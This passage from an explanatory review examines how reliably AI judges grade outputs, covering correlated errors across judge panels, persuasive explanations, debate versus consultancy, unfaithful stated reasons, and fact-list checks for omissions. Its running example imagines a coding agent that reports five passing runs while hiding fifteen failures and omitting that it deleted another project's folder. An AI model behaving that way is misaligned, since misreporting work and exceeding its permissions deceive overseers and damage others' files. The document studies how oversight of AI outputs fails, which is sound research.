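Eight votes with a correlation ρ of 0.6 are worth 8/5.2, or about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise this number above 1/ρ, about 1.7 here. The same formula applies to several reports from one source when their errors follow a normal distribution.

The effective number of votes describes how much an average varies but does not fully determine how often a majority is right. Suppose five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least three are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84 per cent. If they always vote the same way, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time. The table adds two panels of judges between these extremes, both with a correlation of 0.6.

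| How the five judges err | Effective votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 84% |
| All give one shared verdict on 60% of items and judge the rest independently | 1.5 | 75% |
| All are right on 58% of items, and each is right 28% of the time on the rest | 1.5 | 64% |
| Identically | 1 | 70% |

In the third panel, the majority vote does worse than a single judge because most members get the hard items wrong and outvote the minority that gets them right.

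### Measured error correlation

Errors in real panels are strongly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. These rates of agreement cannot stand in for ρ in the formula. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

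Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade others, so the grading model marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grading model's own company. Stronger models scored too low because the grading model marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

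Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation used in the formula. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

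The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge and an average of about 67.5 per cent for the nine. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, since an engineer without labelled examples would not know which judge was best. Some of the errors are also debatable, because a third of the items were drawn from those on which the human annotators disagreed most. But the effective number was still only 2.0 in a test on pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the panel was right 93 per cent of the time.

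Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate recent models were more strongly correlated. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only if the analyst ignored the judges' shared errors.

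These engineers and analysts treat correlated verdicts as independent when they combine them. A judge makes a similar mistake when it counts three reprints as three confirmations, and correcting one mistake does not correct the other. The judges' mistake can also cause the correlation between their verdicts, because the same reprints mislead all of them. In Metales and colleagues' test with three different wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 80 false claims and phi4 accepted 97 per cent, so a majority vote of the three would have accepted every false claim.

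### Weighting judges by reliability

Giving better judges more weight can improve a panel. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes a way to do this without human labels. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer i has a hidden quality sᵢ and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The method, called BT-σ, adds a reliability parameter for each judge and estimates it together with the quality of the answers from the judges' pairwise comparisons. On standard test sets for generated text, it consistently ranked answers better than a plain average of the judges did. The estimated reliabilities correlated strongly with how consistent each judge was, for example whether it preferred A to C when it preferred A to B and B to C.

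Consistency is a useful clue when some judges are noisy, but much less so when the judges share a mistake. If most of a panel reliably prefers reports that omit failed runs, a method that uses only their comparisons cannot distinguish this from good judgement, and it may give the one dissenting judge a low weight. Kohli tried weighting by accuracy and a classic method for estimating annotators' error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy the panel had lost compared with independent voting.

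Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of trusted examples to measure their accuracy and the errors they share, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new data. To test for omissions, those examples would have to include outputs with known gaps, since a judge that is accurate on everything else may still miss what was left out.

### When the whole panel misses an omission

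Panels work best against errors that vary from one judge or one answer to the next. If a judge detects the omitted failures in some attempts but not others, repeated attempts can help, although combining eight answers only slightly improved omission detection in Fox and colleagues' clinical test. A panel's accuracy also depends on its voting rule. Suppose five independent judges each detect a certain kind of omission 30 per cent of the time. A majority will flag it only 16 per cent of the time, less often than a single judge would. If one judge's flag is enough, the panel will catch 83 per cent of these omissions. But if each judge also wrongly flags 5 per cent of complete outputs, the panel will wrongly flag 23 per cent of them.

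Neither rule helps if all five judges overlook the omission every time. Using different models doesn't help either if they all see the same report and nothing in it indicates that runs are missing. Giving one judge the full record of the agent's runs would help more than adding five judges who see only the report, provided that its objection alone can block approval.

*JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual errors. It looks for situations in which panel members tend to miss the same false claim, and sends risky approvals to a further check against evidence. It checks approvals because judges who all miss a false claim will approve it unanimously, and a system that escalated only disagreements would not catch the error.

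## Verdicts on one-sided and mixed evidence

A grader with the full record of the coding agent's runs might note both the five passes and the fifteen failures, yet still conclude that the repair works. Another grader might know it has heard only the agent's side and still accept the agent's conclusion. Noticing these problems helps only if the grader takes them into account in its verdict.

### Definite verdicts on mixed evidence

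In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether judges use a label for mixed evidence when they have one. Each judge read a factual claim and the evidence on it, then either gave a definite verdict ("supports" or "refutes") or declined to take a side ("conflicting" or "not enough evidence"). The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a public collection in which annotators had gathered the evidence and assigned the same four labels. They had labelled 150 of these claims "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", and the other 100 "supports" or "refutes". The judges received only the annotators' evidence, so they should have had both sides of any conflict.

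One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) voted "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The table compares this panel with four newer judges that worked alone, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

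| Judge | Definite verdicts on conflicting claims | Definite verdicts on insufficient evidence | Correct verdicts on clear-cut claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 29% | 79% |

Mistral's low rate on conflicting claims partly reflects a general tendency to label claims as conflicting, since it also gave that label to 18 per cent of the clear-cut claims. The judges made similar errors when the evidence was insufficient, although those rates rest on only 35 claims. Xu concludes that judges underuse the label for insufficient evidence as well as the one for conflicting evidence.

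The prompt behind these figures strongly favoured the label "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for the label, told judges not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples, all labelled "conflicting". When Xu only named and briefly described the four labels, the four newer judges gave definite verdicts on 59 to 64 per cent of the conflicting claims. The paper is inconsistent about whether the stronger prompt also made judges misapply "conflicting" to clear-cut claims, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from judges getting better at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

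These judges had all the evidence, so their failure differs from naive inference. Retrieving the missing logs could help a grader that was given only the five passing runs, but not one that approves the repair even though its input describes the fifteen failures.

### Seeing the conflict and deciding anyway

To find out whether the judges had overlooked the conflict or had seen it and taken a side anyway, Xu gave each judge the same claims again in a new session. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quotation for each. The prompt did not mention verdicts.

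GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 7.5 and 11.6 per cent, respectively, of the clear-cut claims that they had judged correctly. When asked the same question, the other two judges reported a conflict in little more than half of the claims that they themselves had labelled conflicting, so Xu excluded their results under a rule set in advance.

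When asked directly, a judge may notice something it had not noticed when choosing its verdict. In another test, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its own list in the prompt. Terra still gave 27 definite verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of these cases its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 definite verdicts. These lists typically contained two items supporting the other side.

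How serious the errors are depends on the AVeriTeC labels, which nobody has independently validated. The annotators agreed fairly well overall (κ = 0.619), but the collection does not report agreement on the "conflicting" label separately. Xu had two people label 20 claims as a trial for a larger audit. One marked three claims as conflicting, and the other marked two different ones. The larger audit did not go ahead, so nobody has confirmed how often the judges were wrong. A careful reader might also answer "refutes" to the claim about face masks.

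The finding that each judge is inconsistent depends less on the annotators. The prompt's rule was to prefer "conflicting" when the evidence contains both supporting and refuting elements. When asked, Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 identified both in most of the disputed cases, yet they had given one-sided verdicts. Those verdicts were wrong under the prompt's rule, given the judges' own reading of the evidence.

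The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to other settings. On a second set of claims, which Xu built by combining contradictory sentences from Wikipedia, the four judges gave definite verdicts on 24 to 38 per cent of the conflicting claims. gpt-oss-120b did best on this set, although it had done worst on AVeriTeC. Many of these conflicts may be updates to an article, where trusting the later version is correct. gpt-oss-120b also gave different verdicts on 22 per cent of comparable AVeriTeC claims when a different service hosted it.

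### What the remedies left

Without the label "conflicting", the panel gave a definite verdict on 89 per cent of the conflicting claims. Offering the label reduced this to 18.7 per cent, and Xu then tried several ways to reduce it further.

| Rule for the panel | Definite verdicts on conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on clear-cut claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge chooses it | 10.0% | 67% |
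| Withhold definite verdicts with confidence below 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| A separate check for mixed evidence can veto a definite verdict | 10.0% | 65% |
| Veto and confidence rule together | 6.0% | 56% |

Majority voting hid some disagreement among the judges. In 13 of the 27 wrong definite verdicts with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that had not taken a side. In the other 14, all three judges chose the same side. Confidence did little to distinguish wrong verdicts, since it averaged 0.90 for definite verdicts on conflicting claims and 0.93 for correct definite verdicts. In the separate check, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke each claim into parts and assessed the evidence for each part. It reported mixed evidence for only 46 per cent of the panel's wrong definite verdicts, and also for 21 per cent of the clear-cut claims.

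In Xu's sample, each rule lost roughly one correct verdict on a clear-cut claim for every wrong definite verdict it prevented. But the sample has a much larger share of conflicting claims than the collection it came from. In AVeriTeC's development set, only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are clear-cut. At the same rates, returning "conflicting" whenever any one judge does would prevent about 3 wrong definite verdicts in that set and lose about 47 correct ones.

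Having a judge list the evidence before its verdict reduced the rate of definite verdicts on conflicting claims from 29 to 18 per cent for Terra, from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 48 to 39 for gpt-oss-120b. Mistral did not improve. Terra avoided 17 wrong definite verdicts but called 11 more clear-cut claims conflicting, so much of its gain came from using that label more often. gpt-oss-120b avoided 14 without calling more clear-cut claims conflicting.

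### When the answer comes with an explanation

Xu's judges saw evidence for both sides, but many judges see only one, because a system often submits its answer with an argument for it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such arguments on 14 judges that can read images. A judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The same 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, appeared with and without an explanation.

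Cai and colleagues used three kinds of explanation, all written by GPT-5.4 mini: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning the model had produced along with the answer, and an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as making threats or packing in information. The table shows how often judges rejected wrong answers.

| Judge | No explanation | Plain | Step by step | Persuasive |
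|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 39.3% |

Judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by an average of 12.7 points when the answer came with a plain justification, 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. On average, then, persuasion added nothing beyond the effect of a plain justification. Persuasive techniques that other models rated as more rhetorical were no more effective than the rest.

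The explanations made judges more lenient without making them clearly worse at telling right from wrong. Rejection of correct answers also fell, from 23.3 to about 12 per cent. Cai and colleagues separate leniency from accuracy with two measures from signal detection theory. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *r* the share of right answers that it rejects, then

discriminability = z(w) − z(r)

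criterion = ½ × (z(w) + z(r))

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. A lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Putting the average rates into these formulas gives a criterion of −0.46 without an explanation and −0.84 with a plain one, while discriminability barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. Overall accuracy hides the shift because the additional correct answers that judges accept largely offset the additional wrong ones. It fell by less than two points.

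Judges became slightly stricter when an answer came with generic text that gave it no specific support, and much stricter when it came with an explanation taken from a different question. But a model can also write a specific, plausible explanation for a wrong answer, so a judge should learn little from its presence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, rejected more wrong answers with every kind of explanation. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, explanations made Luna more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in images. The increase in leniency was largest among the eight open-source judges, whose rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points.

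The judges sometimes accepted wrong answers to questions they could usually answer correctly themselves. On 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93 per cent of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84 per cent of wrong answers to these questions when the answers came without an explanation, and 77 per cent when they came with a persuasive one.

Cai and colleagues also tried changing the prompt for ten judges that saw persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by 25 per cent in relative terms, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13 per cent. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

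Because these explanations could misdescribe the image, the study does not isolate the effect of selected evidence. One additional test came closer because it put a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The object was really in the image, but marking it could still lead the judge towards the wrong answer. On the separate set of questions about objects, 12 judges rejected 73 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5 per cent with a plain one, and 50 per cent when the image also had the red box.

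### One advocate choosing the quotations

Research on AI debate offers a closer test of selected evidence. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge that knows less than they do. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed the consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time.

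Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The consultant could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The judge could therefore trust that the marked quotations were genuine, but the consultant chose which ones to show.

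| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Language-model judges did only slightly better than chance when a single advocate gave them genuine quotations, a setup called consultancy. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, judges became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. In a debate, an opponent can quote a passage that the first model left out, but in consultancy the judge has to ask for it. The most common error by human judges in consultancy was failing to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar finding from a 2023 study by Michael and others, in which many errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

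Real systems usually defend an answer they have chosen themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation across nine tasks by analysing only the cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have picked. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing when its answer was right and when it was wrong. On questions without a source text, the consultant was right 84 per cent of the time, so a judge that trusted it would usually be right but would seldom catch its errors. In debates, the judges caught more of these errors but also rejected more correct answers.

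On the tasks with a source text, judges did best when they could read the text. Even weak models used the information better when they read it directly than when an advocate presented it. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that showing a judge the source matters more than choosing a stronger judge.

Assigned consultancy is a demanding test because the consultant is wrong so often, and Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline for debate for that reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that consultancy can be artificially weak when a model has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The two 2024 studies also used models that are now old.

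Later studies found that a single advocate can do harm, but their results differ on whether adding an opponent helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single advocate, called a consultant, and from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with a debate. The consultant also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

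*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language-model judges fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent under consultancy. It also fell under debate, from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but that drop was not statistically significant. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent in a group of judges that started out mostly correct, and raised it from 11 to 21 per cent in a group that started out mostly mistaken.

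### What judges say moved them

An engineer might try to catch such errors by reading the judge's reasons. This works only if the reasons mention what influenced the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six older judges. Each judge compared two texts, picked the better one and briefly explained why. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, for example that the author was educated or uneducated, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

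The table gives results for 100 pairs of creative-writing samples. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first text when the favoured label ("recent" or "educated") moved from the second text to the first.

| Judge | Shift towards "recent" | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" | Explanations mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
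| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points depending on the date label, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. When judging answers to factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46 and 57 per cent of their explanations, respectively, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

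Mentioning a label did not show that it had an effect either. On the factual questions, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its explanations and Gemma in 25 per cent, but the ethnicity label did not consistently shift either model's choices. An engineer who relied on the explanations would have wrongly suspected that ethnicity influenced the choices and missed several real influences.

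The prompt asked for only a brief reason and placed it after the verdict, so these judges may have been justifying choices they had already made. Some labels could also be relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date. The study did not test newer judges or ask judges to reason before giving a verdict.

A judge that writes its reasons first can still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. Xu's judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and when they also listed the evidence beforehand, they often took a side even though they had listed evidence against it. Xu also looked for signs of doubt in the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to the possible next words. When the model began to write its verdict, it gave its chosen label a probability of almost 1. In all 57 cases where it took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most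 likely continuations. The written explanation had apparently determined the verdict by then, so those probabilities showed no sign of doubt.

A judge's reasons can still help an engineer find a specific mistake, such as a misread number. To find out what influences the verdict, the engineer has to change the input and see whether the verdict changes. For the coding agent, the engineer could have the judge grade the same test logs with and without the agent's explanation, and then with the fifteen failures added. If adding the failures doesn't change the grade, the judge is not using them, even if its comments mention them.

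## Prompts, reasoning and fact lists as remedies

An engineer who finds that a grader ignores the fifteen failures will probably change the prompt first. A line such as "be sceptical of the agent's report" is easy to add, and the grader may then flag more reports that hide failures. If it also flags more honest reports, it may only have become stricter.

When Cai and colleagues instructed their image-reading judges to be conservative, Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate for wrong answers with a persuasive explanation rose by 22.7 percentage points, but its rejection rate for correct answers also rose, from 9.8 to 24.8 per cent. Discriminability, the measure from the previous section that compares these two rates, was 0.64 with and without the instruction, so the judge had become stricter without getting better at recognising wrong answers.

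Gemini 3 Flash came closer to a real improvement when it had to work out its own answer before judging. It rejected 37.4 per cent of wrong answers instead of 30.8, while its false-alarm rate barely changed (5.4 against 5.2 per cent). Most other judges did not benefit in this way. The table gives average rates for ten judges, with discriminability calculated from those averages.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Discriminability |
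|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 |

None of the five sentences clearly helped. The warning about persuasion barely changed the averages, and all of the small rise in rejected wrong answers came from one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. After the warning, that judge rejected 9.6 points more wrong answers, but also 7.1 points more correct ones.

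### Five attempts to improve the clinical judges

Fox and colleagues tested remedies more thoroughly on their judges of clinical notes. They varied what the judge checks, how it answers, how many times it answers and how the prompt is worded, and they used a program to search for better prompts. They call detection usable if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10 per cent.

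The first three changes distinguish the eight judges in the earlier table. Telling a judge to check for omissions raised its paired discrimination by 0.052 on average, asking for a score instead of a yes or no raised it by 0.053, and combining eight answers raised it by 0.036. None of these changes produced usable detection. The instruction to check for omissions raised both detection and false alarms, and asking for a score lowered both. Combining eight answers mostly broke ties. For the judge that scored support and completeness, it raised the share of omission pairs in the right order from 27 to 43 per cent, but also raised the share in the wrong order from 10 to 16 per cent.

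The instruction about completeness can make a judge more suspicious even of texts that omit nothing. MEDEC, the dataset of clinical texts with wrong statements, contains no omissions, but adding the instruction to an otherwise identical prompt raised the share of faulty texts that the judge flagged from 87.8 to 96.8 per cent, and the share of error-free texts it flagged from 52.8 to 72.9 per cent. At thresholds that gave each prompt a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the judge detected the same share of errors with either prompt.

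One change of wording did better. The prompt for the judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in production includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Detection fell from 16.4 to 13.1 per cent after the line was deleted, but adding an instruction to report omissions then raised it to 25.6 per cent. The false-alarm rate was 12.1 per cent for all three versions, so the judge became better at discriminating, not just stricter. Fox and colleagues still don't count the change as a working remedy, because the false-alarm rate is above their limit and paired discrimination reached only 0.556.

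The automated searches used GEPA, a published method for improving prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on a set of examples, then gives a second model a written account of the mistakes so that it can rewrite the prompt. It keeps the new version if it scores better. In the first of three searches, the winning prompt flagged 2 of 22 clean notes, an acceptable 9.1 per cent. On notes not used in the search, it flagged 21.9 per cent of the clean notes and 23.0 per cent of those with an omission. The second search found no prompt better than the one it started with.

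The third search had stricter safeguards. Fox and colleagues used 45 consultations to generate rewrites, 20 to decide which ones to keep, and 47 for a single test at the end. The best rewrite of a prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations but lost 2.3 points on the 47. For a judge of whole notes, the gain in the final test was 0.4 points, much smaller than the differences of up to 11.8 points between three runs of the original prompt on the same notes. Without the final test, an engineer would have adopted a fact-checking prompt that did not help. Even on the 20 consultations, the evidence for that prompt was weak, because it did better than the original on eight pairs and worse on three.

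All three searches tested their prompts with reasoning switched off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens. The winning prompt from the first search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which takes more than 1,024 tokens. The searches therefore could not show how well this prompt would work if the judge had room to follow it.

### Listing the facts first

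Fox and colleagues think ordinary judges fail because the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to look up. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does. *Enumerate-then-check* replaces the open question with a series of specific ones. Applied to the coding agent, it would have four steps:

1. A model reads the full record of the agent's work and lists the facts that a complete report should contain. It does not see the report, which could otherwise influence what it lists.
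2. A second model removes facts that are duplicated or that the record does not support, and grades the others by importance.
3. The judge checks whether the report contains each remaining fact.
4. A fixed rule turns the answers into a verdict. Here the rule is to flag the report if any critical fact is absent.

The result might look like this:

| Fact on the list | Result of the audit | In the report? |
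|---|---|---|
| Five runs passed | Supporting | Yes |
| Fifteen of the twenty runs failed | Critical | No |
| The agent deleted another project's folder | Critical | No |
| The agent tested only on Linux | Supporting | No |
| The agent renamed a variable | Peripheral | No |
| A slow network caused the failures | Removed, as the record does not support it | – |

The judge flags the report because it omits the fifteen failures and the deleted folder. It would have passed the report if the only missing facts had been those about Linux and the variable. The engineer also learns which facts are missing, but would have to search for them if the judge gave only a score of 6 out of 10.

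Fox and colleagues' pipeline works the same way with transcripts and clinical notes. It extracts about 39 facts per note, keeps about 38 after the audit, and searches a second time for any fact the judge failed to find.

The fourth step's rule about critical facts detects more omissions than a threshold on coverage, the share of facts that the note contains. On the notes from the 47 consultations, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent, a coverage threshold detected 7.6 per cent of the notes with an omission, while the rule detected 20.6 per cent from the same answers. No coverage threshold separates the notes well, because one missing fact among 38 lowers coverage by less than three points. Clean notes averaged 95.3 per cent coverage and notes with an omission 92.9 per cent. Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing these results, but it also worked on answers from an earlier trial,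 and it did slightly better on the notes they had not used to devise it.

They compared the pipeline with the winner of the first prompt search, this time with reasoning switched on and a limit of 12,000 tokens. This *evolved prompt* makes a single model list the facts, check them and score the note. The judge flags a note if at least two of three runs score it below 10. The table shows results for all 293 notes with an omission and all 112 clean notes, with discriminability calculated from the two rates.

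| Judge | Omissions detected | False alarms | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| Pipeline: any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Pipeline: any critical or supporting fact absent | 59.0% | 35.7% | 0.59 |
| Evolved prompt: score below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |
| Evolved prompt: score below 9 | 14.3% | 0.9% | 1.30 |

The pipeline and the evolved prompt are both much better than the ordinary judge at telling notes with an omission from notes without one. If 18 per cent of notes contain an omission, about 67 per cent of the pipeline's flags and 57 per cent of the evolved prompt's would be correct, compared with 22 per cent for the best ordinary judge. Extending the pipeline's rule to supporting facts makes it stricter but worse at telling the two kinds of note apart, because good notes often leave such facts out.

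Both methods miss most omissions, but the evolved prompt detects significantly more than the pipeline, including 58.9 per cent of the critical ones against the pipeline's 39.7 per cent. The prompt costs $0.046 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline when there is only one note per consultation. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and its flags specify the missing fact.

### Reasoning, the list and the separate checks

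The two methods differ from an ordinary judge in several ways, so Fox and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives paired discrimination on the 131 omission pairs from the 47 consultations.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the pipeline's fact list in its prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
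| Handwritten prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Evolved prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.786 | – |

Reasoning helps some judges considerably and others hardly at all. It closes about half the gap between the plain scoring judge and the method that checks each fact. Omissions remain harder to detect than added or altered content, because reasoning improves detection of both. The difference between them grew with reasoning, although this comparison had only 20 pairs with added or altered content.

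It is less clear how much of the evolved prompt's success comes from its instructions. With reasoning, it orders pairs no better than the plain scoring judge (0.669 against 0.670). Its practical advantage is that it gives nearly all clean notes exactly 10, so any lower score is a warning. Without reasoning, the same prompt detected only 10.3 per cent of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9.6 per cent. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain judge would also give clean notes a 10 if it could reason. They treat the evolved prompt as independent support for listing facts, since the search produced that strategy without their help, but reasoning alone could explain some or all of its success.

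The case for the pipeline is stronger because its checks use no reasoning. Giving the plain judge the fact list raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634, about 30 per cent of the way to the pipeline's 0.786. Fox and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to answering a separate question about each fact. This split is approximate, since the 0.634 comes from one run and is within the range of the best ordinary judge on these pairs. Still, a judge that has the list but gives one overall score seems to lose much of the information, since its scores took only four different values across 198 notes.

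Splitting the judgement into smaller questions helps only if the questions concern particular facts. G-Eval, which scores several general qualities, did no better than the ordinary judges. A method that wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation scored 0.647 on the full set of notes. It flagged 67.7 per cent of the notes with an omission and 50.9 per cent of the clean ones.

The exception mentioned earlier, which did better on omissions than on added content, was modelled on RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library. It extracts about 62 facts from a transcript, without auditing them, and checks whether each one is in the note. These checks were informative. The share of facts found in a note gave a paired discrimination of 0.817 on omissions, higher than that of any ordinary judge. But the method flagged any note that did not cover the whole list, and this rule made it useless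 because it flagged 98.7 per cent of the clean notes. With a threshold that kept false alarms to 10 per cent, it detected 20.9 per cent of the omissions.

### The circularity objection

Fox and colleagues built their benchmark by listing the facts in each transcript, and their pipeline judges notes by doing the same. The same model lists the facts in both, and the model that audits them in the pipeline also verified the benchmark's deletions. The pipeline might therefore do well only because it repeats the procedure that produced the benchmark's answers.

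Fox and colleagues reply that the RAGAS-style method used different prompts and a different model to extract its facts, yet scored 0.801 on the pairs where the pipeline's checks averaged 0.786. They also cite the test in which the extraction step recovered almost every fact on lists people had written before the pipeline existed, and DeLucia and colleagues' similar results for ordinary judges. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten.

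These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on a particular model or prompt. A broader objection remains, because the benchmark defines an omission as the absence of a listed fact, which suits any method that lists facts. DeLucia and colleagues show that ordinary judges also fail on other material, but not that fact lists succeed there. The physician's review is the most relevant evidence, but the physician was Fox, who designed the benchmark. When he regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule, he called only one critical at first, and six after considering the context. He thought all ten were clinically important.

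In Yang and colleagues' work on coding agents, GPT-6 Astra did better as a judge when it checked claims one by one. This offers some support from another field, but the judge could see those claims in the report, so the result supports specific checks in general more than it supports using fact lists to catch omissions.

### Restated facts, added content and real notes

Neither method works when a note still states the deleted fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the evolved prompt flagged four, which is close to its false-alarm rate. A judge may be right to pass these notes, as the earlier section explained. When readers need to find a fact under a particular heading, Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tried it.

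Fact lists are also poor at catching inventions. An invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the note, so the note still passes every check. The pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight ordinary judges. The pipeline therefore needs a second judge to check whether the source supports the note. The evolved prompt checks for both omissions and unsupported content, and it scored 0.978 on added or altered content.

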